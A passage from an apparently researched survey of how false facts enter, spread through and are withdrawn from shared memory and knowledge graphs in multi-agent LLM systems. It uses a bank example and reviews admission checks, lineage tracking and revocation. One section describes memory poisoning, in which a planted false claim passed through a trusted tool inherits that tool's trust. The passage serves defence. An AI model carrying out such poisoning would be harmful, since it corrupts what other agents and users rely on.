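To address this, Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims between consecutive answers. Overall, later agents corrected 35.2% of the tracked claims, deleted 11.4%, weakened 19.4%, kept 21.3% unchanged and made 7.3% worse. Another 3.8% started out correct before a later agent damaged or removed them, so these percentages are not quite survival rates either.

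These results are encouraging for subjects that models know well, but less so for the bank's private records. The researchers also planned chains of five and seven agents and tests with planted errors, but their results tables cover only natural errors in the shorter chains.

### Multiplying escape probabilities

If a bank knows how often each check misses an error, it may want to predict how many errors will get past all of them. Singh and Pawar propose multiplying the escape probabilities:

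P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_(n−1)

where n is the number of agents and s_k is the probability that an error escapes the check at handoff k. For their three checks on financial figures, the escape probabilities were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%, which gives 10.6%.

Their own results contradict this prediction. Together, the three checks caught 76.9% of the 346 planted errors and missed the other 80. That leaves 23.1% undetected, more than twice the predicted share.

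Each probability is based on all 346 errors, but the formula would be correct only if each covered just the errors that had escaped every earlier check, as in the worked example above. The published totals confirm that the probabilities cover all 346. The first check missed 24.6% of the errors, or 85. If the second check had caught 51.7% of those 85, it would have added 44 to the total caught. The second and third checks together added only five, raising the total from 261 to 266.

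As a share of all 346 errors, 51.7% is about 179 errors. The first check had caught most of these, but the next agent left them in its output. The confidence interval also suggests that the percentage is a share of all 346 errors, because it extends about 5.5 percentage points on either side, as expected for a sample of that size. For a sample of 85, it would extend about 11 points.

The correct calculation multiplies the share of errors that escaped the first check (24.6%) by the share of those that also escaped the other two (80 of 85, or 94%). This gives 23.1%, the observed result. The later checks found few of the errors that the first had missed, but they gave the agents more chances to remove errors it had already found.

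This is unsurprising, because all three checks used the same program. As with a panel of judges, adding checks helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Before adding a check, a bank should find out how many errors the new check catches that the existing ones miss.

Singh and Pawar compare their 10.6% with the 16.2% of planted errors that remained in the final report, and attribute the gap to rounding and changes in number format. But the share of errors that escape detection is not the same as the share that survive, because an agent can omit a false number that no check noticed or keep one that a check flagged. Even without any checks, only 60.7% of the planted errors reached the final report. The formula leaves out this loss, so its prediction that 8% to 12% of errors would survive a longer chain of six agents is also unreliable.

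### Deciding whether an agent adopted the error

All these measures depend on a judge, usually a language model, to decide whether an output contains the false fact. A reviewing agent might write, "The graph lists Boreal as Acme's owner, but the news item reports only talks." A judge that looks only for the false claim will count this sentence as containing it, even though the agent has caught the error.

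*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes a case where this reversed a study's conclusion. Three agents planned a trip by exchanging text, and the experimenter had planted a wrong destination in the booking agent's instructions. In the main comparison, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, a judge flagged 28.9% of the facts it checked when the agents worked separately and 55.4% when every agent saw the others' full outputs. Rodrigues had interpreted such an increase as errors spreading between agents.

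Three other models then re-examined the saved outputs. For each fact, they classified whether the agent had asserted a wrong value, attributed a wrong value to someone else, given the correct value or not mentioned the subject. Sharing outputs raised the error rate by 20 points when every mention of a wrong value counted as an error. The rate fell by 2 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, when only wrong values that the agents asserted themselves were counted. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source, and none adopted it. Rodrigues withdrew the original claim.

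This doesn't prove that sharing outputs is harmless. People have not yet checked the new labels, the main comparison includes only ten runs with full sharing, and the agents had instructions to point out discrepancies. When the agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B, 2 of 40 teammate outputs did adopt the wrong destination. In later runs with Claude judges, the effect was a 5-point fall if both judges had to agree and a 1.6-point rise if one was enough.

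Xie and colleagues avoid much of this problem by defining adoption as committing to a false claim or using it as a premise, not merely repeating it. They add that searching for matching text can miss adoption, because an agent can paraphrase the claim or rely on it without stating it. For example, "Boreal's group owes 65 million" depends on the false triple but does not mention Acme or ownership.

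Even numbers can be hard to match. Singh and Pawar's program failed to find 3.2% of the planted errors immediately after planting, because the log might contain 71200 where the text had "$71.2B". No survival rate measured this way could exceed 96.8%. Experimenters can make matching easier by planting a distinctive value. If Acme's loans are 25.37 million in the test copy, a total of 65.37 million in the report probably came from adding them to Boreal's 40 million. Experimenters would still need the clean run to show that the agent added them because of the false triple.

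If people check a sample of the judge's decisions, the bank can correct for its average error. Let s be the share of real adoptions that the judge recognizes, and f the share of other outputs that it wrongly labels as adoption. Then

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose s is 90% and f is 5%. The 45% survival rate in the worked example becomes 47%, and the 5% rate in clean runs becomes zero, so the effect of planting is 47 points instead of 40. In this case, the judge's mistakes account for all the false claims counted in the clean runs.

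This correction works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate in both kinds of run. It would have failed in the travel experiment, because agents that saw each other's outputs quoted far more wrong values, and the judge counted the quotations as errors. The people checking the judge would need to sample outputs from both kinds of run.

Some kinds of error are also harder to judge than others. Yu, Lu and colleagues compared the scores of their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the combined scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement, the result was 0.87 for factual errors but only 0.60 for hallucinations. Because the reference scores also came from models, both figures measure agreement between models rather than accuracy.

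### Planted and natural errors

Planting an error lets the experimenter know what the error is and where it starts, but it can exaggerate or understate the danger. In the worked example, the risk agent read 80% of the planted triples, probably a much larger share than it would read of ordinary facts. Suppose agents write 1,000 facts a week and 2.4% of them are faulty, the anomaly rate that Shi and colleagues found in DualGraph. Multiplying the 24 faults by the 40-point effect of planting predicts about ten false claims in the week's reports. If the risk agent reads only 10% of ordinary facts, and the two later rates stay at 75%, the predicted number is between one and two.

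Natural errors can also be much smaller than planted ones. The model that recorded 27.2 billion kronor instead of 27.1 billion was wrong by 0.4%. Singh and Pawar's checks allowed a difference of 2%, so they would have accepted that figure.

Planting errors can also understate how far real ones spread. Agents that run on the same model seem poor at catching each other's mistakes, and planting a randomly changed number would not test for this.

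A compromise is to plant real errors found by auditing the graph. The bank could have people compare a sample of stored triples with their sources, then put the false ones, one at a time, into a clean copy that has corrected versions of the same facts. It would then know exactly where each error started, and the errors would be of the kind its own agents make. The test would leave out errors that the auditors missed, and those may be the ones that survive longest in the graph.

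## Checking facts before they enter the graph

A false fact is easiest to stop before any other agent has read it. Admission control checks every proposed fact before it enters the shared graph. When an agent proposes (Boreal, owns, Acme), the system can store the triple, reject it, hold it until more evidence arrives, or leave it in that agent's private memory. An admission check protects every agent that might later query the graph, whereas a handoff check examines what one agent passes to the next.

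Admission rules test quite different things.

| Rule | What the proposed fact must show | Result for (Boreal, owns, Acme) |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeated extraction gives the same fact | Passes if the model misreads the item every time |
| Agreement | Several agents support it | Passes if they all rely on the first agent |
| Authority | It comes from a trusted type of source | Fails, but so would a correct news report |
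| Fit with the graph | It obeys the schema and contradicts nothing | Passes |
| Source support | The cited passage states it | Fails if the check distinguishes talks from ownership |

### Fit with the graph

Many systems first check facts against the schema, because a program can do this with little compute. *OntoLogX* (2025) describes a system that turns security logs into graphs and sends any schema violations back to the model for correction. If the model runs out of attempts, the system outputs an empty graph. This keeps malformed facts out of the database, but it also discards any correct facts in the failed graph.

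The climate system built by Acharya and colleagues applies three checks in order. The first checks the fact against the schema, the second checks that the quoted evidence appears in the paper, and the third uses a model to judge the meaning. The second check catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation may not support the fact. The bank's extracting agent could quote "Boreal is in talks to buy Acme" word for word as evidence for an unsupported triple, and the triple would pass the first two checks.

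### Support in the cited passage

*MemTxn* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule for checking whether a source supports a value proposed for text memory. The rule accepts a value only if all its words appear in the cited passage in the same order. It correctly classified all 60 supported values and all 179 false ones, which the researchers had made by inserting a negation, reordering words or substituting words from outside the source. A looser rule that required only 60% of the words to appear accepted all 179 false values, and a Qwen model acting as judge accepted 72 of them.

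The perfect score is little evidence about other kinds of error, because the three alterations are the kind that a word-order rule catches well. The rule would miss dropped words. For example, it would accept the value "eligible" from a passage that says "not eligible", because the passage contains that word. It would also accept the Boreal triple, because it looks for the value "Acme" in the passage and does not check the relation. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not guarantee that the source is true or that each entity has the correct role.

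### ConsistencyGate

Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, use a language model to judge support instead. Their method, published in July 2026, has four steps:

1. An agent extracts a candidate fact from a text.
2. The gate shows a language model the fact and its context, and asks for a score from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported).
3. It asks the same question five times and averages the scores: p = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅) / 5.
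4. It stores the fact if p is at least 0.7.

If the model scored the Boreal triple 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the average would be 0.5 and the gate would reject it.

The main tests used planted errors in text memory, based on two collections of real conversations. For each correct fact, the researchers created a false version by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. Half of the candidates were therefore false. These are the results with Qwen2.5-32B:

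| Result | Long conversations | Shorter conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of correct and false facts | 50 | 41 |
| False share of stored facts, no gate | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| False share of stored facts, with gate | 34.1% | 36.7% |
| Relative reduction | 31.8% | 26.6% |
| Correct facts rejected | 42% | 7% |
| False facts rejected | 70% | 46% |

The last row is calculated from the published rates, which imply that the gate stored 29 correct and 15 false facts from the long conversations, and 38 correct and 22 false facts from the shorter ones. Two larger or newer models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B, reduced the false share to about 19% on the long conversations, but still rejected 32% and 40% of the correct facts.

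Zhang and Li explain that facts in the long conversations were often implicit or spread over many turns, while the gate's prompt required explicit support. In the shorter conversations, people mostly stated facts about themselves directly. The losses are still surprisingly high, given that the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory, where the gate could look for supporting context. This probably also made the false versions easier to catch, but the bank's graph would contain no correct version of the Boreal triple to compare it with.

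On short synthetic texts, the gate reduced the share of false facts to 1.2% without rejecting any correct ones. Zhang and Li treat this result as an upper bound, but it suggests that the method suits documents better than long conversations.

Checking the same fact repeatedly with the same model reduces errors only slightly. In a version of the synthetic test with a variable threshold, 6.9% of stored facts were false when the gate queried Qwen once and 5.6% when it queried ten times. Repetition removes random errors but not consistent ones, whether the model is checking a fact or extracting facts from a document several times and keeping those that recur. If a model misreads "in talks to buy" as "owns" at random in 10% of readings, three readings will all contain the error only once in 1,000 times (0.1³), but if it always misreads the phrase, all three will contain the error every time.

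### When agreement is informative

Discussion between agents improved an actual knowledge graph in a small study, *Towards Adaptive Knowledge Structuring by Multi-Agent Consensus* (Kobayashi and Nakatsuji, 2025). Four agents running on GPT-4o mini built a graph about tea from four dialogues that other agents had generated, with errors arising naturally. Each agent proposed facts and commented on the shared draft, a leader combined the comments, and the agents revised their proposals for up to three rounds.

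Without discussion, the graph had 33 relations (not counting category membership), and the dialogues supported 79% of them, leaving about seven unsupported. With discussion, it had 38, and the dialogues supported 97%, leaving about one unsupported. Kobayashi and Nakatsuji themselves judged which relations were supported. They did not test a single agent revising its own work three times, so some of the gain may come from revision rather than agreement.

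One error the discussion corrected was the reversed triple (BakingSoda, uses, OdorNeutralization). An agent can notice the reversal from general knowledge. But agreement on a fact such as who owns Acme is informative only if each agent read the news item itself or consulted another source.

In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) propose an admission rule called GovMem. It groups observations that share a source, prompt, tool or earlier message, and does not count them as independent votes. Knowing which observations are connected is difficult.

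### A benchmark of admission rules

In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (September 2026), Li, Wang and colleagues tested how well such rules work when they have to infer these connections. The researchers wrote fictional scenarios, so they knew which claims were true and which documents copied others. They gave the admission rules the documents but not the record of copying. In one scenario, two agents read conflicting reports about the new head of a county board, and two rounds later a third agent receives a document confirming one of the names.

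In each run, six agents worked for six rounds with a shared text memory. They read their documents and the memory, then proposed claims with cited sources. The rule under test determined which claims were stored, and a log recorded every read and write. At the end, another model answered a question using only the shared memory. The researchers tested each rule in 100 runs on each of four models: Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 5. The table shows the range across the models.

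| Rule | When it stores a claim | False claims stored | True claims stored | False final answers | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Always | 100% | 100% | 32–47% | 65–77% |
| Majority vote | A cited source supports it and nothing visible contradicts it | 11–100% | 10–96% | 34–45% | 62–77% |
| Model as judge | A language model approves it | 33–100% | 32–100% | 19–45% | 40–78% |
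| Independent sources | Two sources support it, after merging near-duplicates | 12–31% | 5–13% | 11–18% | 17% |
| Authority | A recent official source supports it, without contradiction | 12–16% | 13–48% | 6–9% | 58–65% |

The majority vote gave little protection because agents tended to cite documents that supported their claims and leave out those that contradicted them. With Qwen, every false claim passed the vote and was stored. The stricter rule about independent sources blocked most false claims but an even larger share of true ones.

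The researchers tried a consistency check from a published system, A-MemGuard, which compares a claim with its cited documents and the most similar stored beliefs. It did no better than the vote, rejecting none of the false claims with Qwen or Claude, 1% with Gemma and 18% with Llama. The claims matched their sources because the sources were false, so in the terms used here they were faithful copies rather than hallucinated facts. The result therefore shows a limit of checking source support, but not whether such a check would catch the Boreal error.

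The authority rule performed best overall, but it relied on source labels. It never stored a reworded copy of a false claim labeled as ordinary web text, yet when the same copy was labeled as coming from an official register, the final model gave the false answer in 70% of runs. The rule also produced no correct answers in one group of scenarios, apparently because those scenarios had no official source.

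In another set of runs, the researchers gave one agent two documents that made the same claim and varied how the second related to the first. They also tested an ideal rule with perfect information about which documents were copies. Each cell shows how often a rule stored the claim when it was false and when it was true, based on 20 or 40 runs.

| Second document | Independent sources | Authority | Perfect knowledge of copying |
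|---|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copy | 0% false, 0% true | 0% false, 0% true | 0% false, 0% true |
| Reworded copy | 72% false, 100% true | 0% false, 0% true | 0% false, 0% true |
| Independent official document | 90% false, 100% true | 95% false, 100% true | 95% false, 90% true |

Rewording alone defeated the independent-sources rule because the two documents no longer looked like near-duplicates. Perfect knowledge of copying fixed this, but it could not show whether two independent documents were right. In each row, the rules treated true and false claims almost alike.

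In these tests, when one false claim entered the memory without a true alternative, the final model repeated it in 97% to 99% of cases. When the memory also held a true claim, the model gave only the false answer in 15% of cases, though this result comes from only one type of scenario.

### Switching off write-back

Li and colleagues also stopped agents from reading shared claims and writing them back. They repeated 60 of the runs with Qwen and Claude, storing every proposed claim but preventing the agents from reading the shared memory. The final model could still read it.

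| Result | Claude, loop on | Claude, loop off | Qwen, loop on | Qwen, loop off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims proposed per run | 8.3 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| False claims stored, all runs | 28 | 27 | 33 | 33 |
| False final answers | 27% | 23% | 30% | 25% |

With Claude, about three quarters of the proposed claims disappeared, but almost none of the false ones did. The false claims had come from the documents, and the loop mainly increased agreement.

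This is weaker evidence that write-back is harmless than it may seem. The system was already storing everything, so extra agreement could not help a false claim get in. Extra agreement might help under a rule that counts supporters, but the researchers did not test one. They also counted a claim as false only if it asserted the scenario's original falsehood, so a new conclusion drawn from that falsehood, such as "Boreal exceeds its limit", would probably not have counted.

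### Staged commits

Even a good check takes time, and another agent could read a fact before the check finishes. Databases solve a similar problem with transactions, which keep a change provisional until the system commits it. Several of the researchers behind the benchmark applied this idea to agent memory: Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemTX*, describe a system whose records have an entity, an attribute and a value, much like a triple. A new record starts as tentative, and other agents normally cannot see it until it passes four checks:

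1. The writing agent's confidence is at least 0.6, or the source's authority score is at least 0.9.
2. The record is valid at the current time.
3. It does not lose a conflict with another record about the same attribute. If another agent committed a rival value after this transaction began, the new record fails. Otherwise the more authoritative source wins, and a tie between different sources goes to review.
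4. It does not depend on a record that the system is withdrawing.

MemTX also blocks irreversible actions, such as refunds, while relevant drafts remain uncommitted. The bank could use the same approach to stop an agent from cancelling Boreal's credit line because of a tentative triple.

In 90 constructed test cases, agents using MemTX succeeded 76% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. MemTX had the highest success rate on four of the five models and came slightly behind one competitor on the fifth, GPT-5.5. In 24 simulated refund tasks, it was the only system that never allowed an irreversible action based on a wrong value, whichever model was used. The team designed the cases around the failures that MemTX addresses, so they test its mechanisms better than its value in ordinary use.

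MemTX would probably still commit (Boreal, owns, Acme), because the extracting agent may well be confident, the graph holds no conflicting value, and none of the four checks compares the record with the news item. In scripted tests, setting the confidence threshold low enough to disable the first check did not change any safety metric.

MemTX also relies on agents to declare where a record came from. In one group of harder cases, agents copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. MemTX and all eight competing systems failed all of these cases. When an agent resubmitted a rejected, outdated record in a new transaction, MemTX also no longer recognized it as late.

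The order of checks can cause problems too. Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a commercial memory service by writing pairs of contradictory facts. In all 90 cases where both facts were stored, the service correctly marked the older one as outdated. But a duplicate check rejected 206 of the 400 writes before the service could look for contradictions. Some of these rejections came from repetitive test sentences, and the researchers could not tell how many. Still, "Boreal owns Acme" and "Boreal does not own Acme" are similar enough that a duplicate check might discard the correction.

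### Limits on who may write

A bank can also restrict which agents can write to the graph, so that fewer can introduce mistakes. The service that Margalit and colleagues tested gives each agent one of four trust levels. Agents at the lowest level can only read. The second level lets them write within their own group, the third lets them read other groups' memories, and the fourth lets them write to those memories. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes finer controls that set permissions by an agent's role or for individual fields.

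The bank could let the extracting agent write ownership edges, let the risk agent write only risk ratings, and give the other two agents read-only access. The risk agent then couldn't overwrite an ownership edge with its own guess. It could still write a false rating based on a false edge, and the extracting agent could still make the original error. Permissions work better combined with a rule about evidence, such as requiring a second source for any change of ownership.

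Permissions also need testing on the running system. Margalit and colleagues found that an agent at the second-lowest level could read another group's memory, because one part of the software checked only which customer the agent belonged to. The operator fixed the flaw the next day.

### False facts admitted and true facts lost

A stricter rule usually keeps out more true facts as well as more false ones. Qi and colleagues measured this with 120 candidate text memories from agents' work on the researchers' own projects. The errors arose naturally. People judged about 56% of the candidates safe to store automatically.

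| Rule | Unsafe share of stored memories | Safe memories stored | Candidates sent to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store everything | 44.2% | 100% | 0% |
| Check source and scope | 37.1% | 98.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 as judge | 9.7% | 97.0% | 37.5% |
| Send every non-independent claim to people | 3.3% | 88.1% | 49.2% |
| GovMem | 3.2% | 44.8% | 69.2% |

GovMem was the safest by a small margin, but the simpler rule above it stored almost twice as many safe memories and sent fewer candidates to people. Qi and colleagues say their method does not beat the simpler rule.

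Human reviewers also examined 133 candidates from coding agents, chosen because they were important or doubtful. The reviewers approved none for automatic storage, although 11 had passed a verification step. The supposed verification was often just routine output from a testing tool.

A rule's usefulness also depends on how common false facts are. A rule that looks useful when half the candidates are false can block far more true facts than false ones when most candidates are true. Half of the candidates in the ConsistencyGate tests were false, compared with 2.4% of triples in the DualGraph audit. If the bank's agents proposed 1,000 facts, 24 of them false, a rule with the rejection rates from the long conversations would block about 17 false facts and 410 true ones. With the rates from the shorter conversations, it would block 11 false facts and 71 true ones.

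Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. If storing a true fact brings a benefit V, storing a false one does harm C, and the fact has probability p of being true, then storing it is worthwhile when

p > C / (C + V)

If a false fact does 20 times as much harm as a true one does good, the bank should store only facts that are at least 95% likely to be true. It could set a lower threshold for a company's phone number than for the name of its owner.

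Rejecting a true fact can also be dangerous. Suppose Boreal completes its purchase of Acme, but the gate rejects the new triple because the article mentions the purchase only indirectly. The risk agent would see two separate borrowers owing 40 million and 25 million, each under the 60 million limit, and would miss that the group now owes 65 million. For a fact like this, the bank would do better to hold the triple and check the company register. But if it held as many candidates as the simpler rule in the table, it would need about 490 lookups for every 1,000 proposed facts.

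## Tracing and withdrawing a false fact

Suppose an employee discovers that Boreal is only in talks to buy Acme and deletes (Boreal, owns, Acme) from the graph. The risk agent has already used that triple to conclude that Boreal's group owes 65 million and that Boreal exceeds its limit. Both conclusions stay in the graph, so an agent that looks up Boreal later will still find the reported breach. The error is now harder to explain because the triple that caused it is gone. An agent might also write the triple again if it notices that the group total equals Boreal's loans plus Acme's and infers that Boreal owns Acme.

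The survey *Always-On Agents* describes this as a general weakness of agent memory. Many systems can replace an outdated fact, but they rarely re-examine the summaries, skills and commitments that agents derived from it.

### Following the lineage

To withdraw a fact properly, the bank needs a lineage record that lists what each entry rests on. For the Boreal example, it might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Rests on |
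|---|---|---|
| 1 | Boreal owns Acme | News item |
| 2 | Boreal owes 40 million | Loan records |
| 3 | Acme owes 25 million | Loan records |
| 4 | The limit for one borrower is 60 million | Bank policy |
| 5 | Boreal's group owes 65 million | 1, 2 and 3 together |
| 6 | Boreal exceeds its limit | 4 and 5 together |
| 7 | Boreal needs closer monitoring | 6 alone, or a missed payment alone |
| 8 | Report that Boreal is 5 million over | 1 and 6 together |

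Withdrawal then takes four steps:

1. Mark entry 1 as withdrawn.
2. Find the entries that rest on it, which are 5 and 8.
3. Keep any of these that has another complete set of inputs still standing. Withdraw the rest, then repeat steps 2 and 3 for whatever rested on them.
4. Ask the agents to redo the work they based on withdrawn entries.

Entries 5 and 8 have no other support, so they are withdrawn, as is entry 6, which depends on entry 5. Entry 7 stays because the missed payment justifies it even without the breach. The loan amounts and the limit do not depend on the ownership triple. When the risk agent recalculates, it finds that Boreal owes 40 million and is 20 million under its limit.

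An entry's support must lead back to something outside the graph. If an agent had inferred the ownership triple again from the 65 million total, entries 1 and 5 would each appear to justify the other, and a careless procedure would keep both. Marking an entry as withdrawn is safer than deleting it, because the system can then recognize the triple if the extracting agent rereads the same news item and proposes it again.

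### Truth maintenance systems

Doyle (1977) described this method in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving*. The programs in that paper record a justification for each of their beliefs, and when a hypothesis turns out to be wrong, they use these records to update only the affected beliefs. They can also trace a belief back to exactly the assumptions that support it. Doyle used this for dependency-directed backtracking, in which a program that meets a contradiction returns to an assumption that caused it instead of undoing its most recent choice. In a later paper, Doyle notes that the method applies to much more than beliefs and arguments, since it only requires a record of what a system used to compute each result.

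De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, describes the usual design as a problem solver that draws inferences and a truth maintenance system that records them. At the bank, the agents would be the problem solver. De Kleer's own version labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions under which it holds. Entry 7 would have two such sets, one containing the ownership claim and one containing only the missed payment. Rejecting the ownership claim eliminates the first set, but the conclusion still holds under the second. These labels make it easy to see what would change if an assumption were false, but the number of sets can grow exponentially, up to 2ⁿ for n assumptions.

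These systems depend on the problem solver to report every input to every inference, which a conventional program can do. A language model that has just read 50 triples cannot reliably report which three it used, so an agent system has to record more inputs than it needs or risk missing one that the model used.

### Revoking a source in MAP-Graph

In *MAP-Graph* (August 2026), Wang, Yan and colleagues built a shared text memory with a graph that records which agent wrote each memory and what the memory came from. The graph stores the history of the agents' work, not facts about the world, so it is not a knowledge graph in the sense used here. The system errs on the side of recording too much, because each new memory inherits the identifiers of all the memories the agent retrieved and all the sources it could see.

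When someone revokes a source, MAP-Graph makes it unreadable and immediately updates the memories that refer to it directly. More distant descendants stay unchanged until an agent tries to use them. The system then traces their ancestry and finds the revoked source. It keeps the affected memories for auditors but blocks any high-risk action that relies on one. Each memory also has a trust score, which falls to 15% of its previous value if a revoked source appears anywhere in the memory's ancestry.

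The researchers tested MAP-Graph on 2,700 synthetic office, software and research tasks, using Qwen2.5-7B. Of these, 450 involved a planted false source, and another 450 involved a source that someone revoked during the task. The table shows how often each system approved an action it should have stopped, and how often it approved harmless actions.

| System | Wrong approvals, false source | Wrong approvals, revoked source | Harmless actions approved | Tokens per task |
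|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 33.6% | 39.8% | 84.3% | 3,397 |
| Shared memory without checks | 30.9% | 47.6% | 88.8% | 5,008 |
| Labels on each memory, no ancestry | 36.4% | 39.3% | 88.0% | 4,883 |
| MAP-Graph | 0% | 0% | 90.2% | 4,815 |
| MAP-Graph without trust scores | 0% | 0% | 88.8% | 4,886 |
| MAP-Graph, ignoring affected ancestry | 32.9% | 39.8% | 89.2% | 4,814 |

MAP-Graph's advantage came from tracing ancestry. It lost that advantage when it stopped acting on affected ancestors, and labels on individual memories did no better than having no memory. The trust scores were unnecessary for these two groups of tasks, but they reduced wrong approvals across the whole benchmark from 8.6% to 1.5%. MAP-Graph used no more tokens than ordinary shared memory, although this count excludes the computing needed to build and search the graph.

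The agent with no memory also approved about a third of the wrong actions, so much of the failure in the other systems comes from a small model that approves too readily, not from false memories. MAP-Graph's zeros come from applying fixed rules to correct labels. The benchmark labels which sources are untrusted or revoked, so the experiment tests what happens after somebody has found the error. Each configuration ran only once, with simulated actions, and the researchers cleared the memory after every task, so the experiment did not test the much harder case of a false fact that has spread for months.

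MAP-Graph would need two changes to handle the Boreal error well. It revokes whole sources, but the bank would need to revoke only the false triple, because the news item is accurate and revoking it would also affect the correct fact that the companies are in talks. MAP-Graph also has no equivalent of the second justification for entry 7. It marks a memory as affected when any ancestor is revoked, even if other evidence fully supports that memory.

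### Where a fact came from and whether it still holds

Lineage shows where a fact came from, but a fact with a perfect lineage can still be out of date. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a team's travel plan, leaves, and returns after the others have changed the hotel. The saved plan has a genuine source and was correct when the agent stored it. TRACE therefore checks separately whether a memory has a recorded source, whether it is still valid, whether it suits the current task and whether the agent may use it.

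Validity is easiest to check when a later entry explicitly replaces or revokes an earlier one. It is harder to check after implicit invalidation, in which an event undermines an entry without mentioning it. Suppose the bank raises its limit for a single borrower to 70 million. The conclusion that Boreal exceeds its limit would no longer hold, even if Boreal did own Acme. The procedure above will find this conclusion if the lineage record lists the limit as an input, but if the risk agent took the limit from its instructions and never recorded it, nothing links the policy change to the conclusion.

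TRACE looks for such connections by meaning. It first lists recent events that might affect each memory, and a model then judges whether each event invalidates the memory for the current task. The researchers tested this on text memories, with one agent returning to a team of four whose shared information had changed.

On a benchmark of implicit invalidation, TRACE scored 52% with Qwen3.5-122B, 89% with Gemini 3 Flash and 54% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The best of five simpler policies for each model scored 30%, 70% and 27%. For Qwen and DeepSeek, that policy was MemTX, the transactional memory from the previous section. On a benchmark where later entries explicitly replaced earlier ones, TRACE had no consistent advantage, and starting the returning agent with an empty memory gave higher overall accuracy.

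The gains require many more tokens. In a smaller test with Qwen, TRACE used about 500,000 tokens per episode, compared with about 217,000 for the lighter policies. CUPMem, which reconciles memories when agents write them, scored 81% against TRACE's 59%, but used nearly two million tokens. For a shared graph that many agents read, reconciling memories once at the time of writing may still use fewer tokens than repeating the check for every reader, but the study did not test this.

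### A false claim that arrives through a trusted tool

Revocation requires somebody to notice the error. A memory could instead store a probability for each possible value, such as each possible owner of Acme, and let new evidence change it. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tested this approach against planted false claims. The reliability r of each report is

r = min(trust in the source, confidence of the wording)

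Taking the minimum matters because an attacker can control a report's wording. When Singh phrased false claims confidently, a model that judged reliability from the text alone rated them 0.96 on average, compared with 0.25 for hedged claims. Under the formula, confident wording cannot raise a report's score above the trust in its source.

In a simulation, four trusted reports supported the true value and up to 50 reports from a source with a trust score of 0.2 supported a false one. The false value never replaced the true one. Other memories, which kept the latest value or relied on the wording, accepted the false value after one report, and a majority vote accepted it after ten.

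Volume did not help because each repetition made the false value less likely. With two possible values, a report with reliability r multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r), which is 0.25 at r = 0.2. At r = 0.5 a report changes nothing, and above 0.5 each repetition makes the false value more likely. Suppose the two values start out equally likely and the four trusted reports each have a reliability of 0.9. Together they put the odds at 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, in favour of the true value. Fifty false reports at 0.55 would multiply the odds of the false value by about 23,000, enough to make it the more likely one. Singh likewise found that the defence held for trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55.

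The attack succeeded every time when the same false claim came through a trusted tool that had picked it up from an untrusted source, because the memory gave the claim the tool's level of trust. When the simulation instead gave the claim the trust level of its original source, the attack's success rate fell back to zero. Singh supplied the original source and all the trust levels, but did not do the difficult part, which is building a system that can track them through real tools.

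The defence also blocks correct updates from low-trust sources. When the updates came from a source rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% in the cases with the most conflicting reports.

In the bank, the extracting agent is a trusted intermediary, much like the tool. Tracking origins would keep a rumour on an anonymous website from gaining credibility just because the agent extracted it. It would not catch the Boreal error, because the agent misread a reliable newspaper, and the false triple would inherit the newspaper's high level of trust even though the newspaper does not support it.

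### Working backward from a wrong answer

So far, the bank has known which fact was false. More often, an employee would notice only that the report is wrong and have to find out why. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai et al., 2026) describes a way to automate this search. One agent turns the log of a failed run into a graph of who did what, with edges that describe what each step took from an earlier one and how it went wrong later. A second agent starts from a suspicious step and follows the edges backward. It may shift the blame to an earlier step only if the original log confirms the connection, and it stops when no earlier step explains the failure.

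For the Boreal report, the search would start at the claim that Boreal is over its limit and go back to the 65 million total, then the ownership triple, and finally the step where the extracting agent read the news item.

The researchers used Who&When, a collection of logs from failed runs in which people had marked the agent and step responsible. The logs contain messages and actions, not a shared knowledge graph. With Claude Opus 5, the results were:

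| Logs and method | Exact step | Responsible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Teams assembled by an algorithm, plain log | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Teams assembled by an algorithm, influence graph | 55.2% | 71.2% |
| Team designed by hand, plain log | 22.4% | 50.0% |
| Team designed by hand, influence graph | 29.3% | 63.8% |

The first group has only 125 logs, so the improvement from 46.4% to 55.2% is 11 more correct answers. The method seems most useful when the error comes late in a run. In a comparison using Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy for errors at the fifth step or later rose from 10.8% to 40.5%. Giving the method the correct final answer did not help, which suggests that knowing Boreal's true position would not be enough to show where the report went wrong.

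In the first group, the method came within three steps of the error 84% of the time. That would save a person a lot of reading in a long log, but three steps in either direction could cover all of a four-step chain like the bank's. The method's exact answer is wrong almost half the time, which makes it too unreliable to trigger automatic withdrawal. If it identified Acme's loan amount as the error, the bank would withdraw a true fact and keep the false one.

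A shared graph also makes tracing harder because the error may have started in a different run. If the extracting agent wrote the triple in March and the risk agent read it in June, the June log begins with a normal query and a normal result. The search can continue only if the triple includes a link to the March log.

### Where lineage breaks

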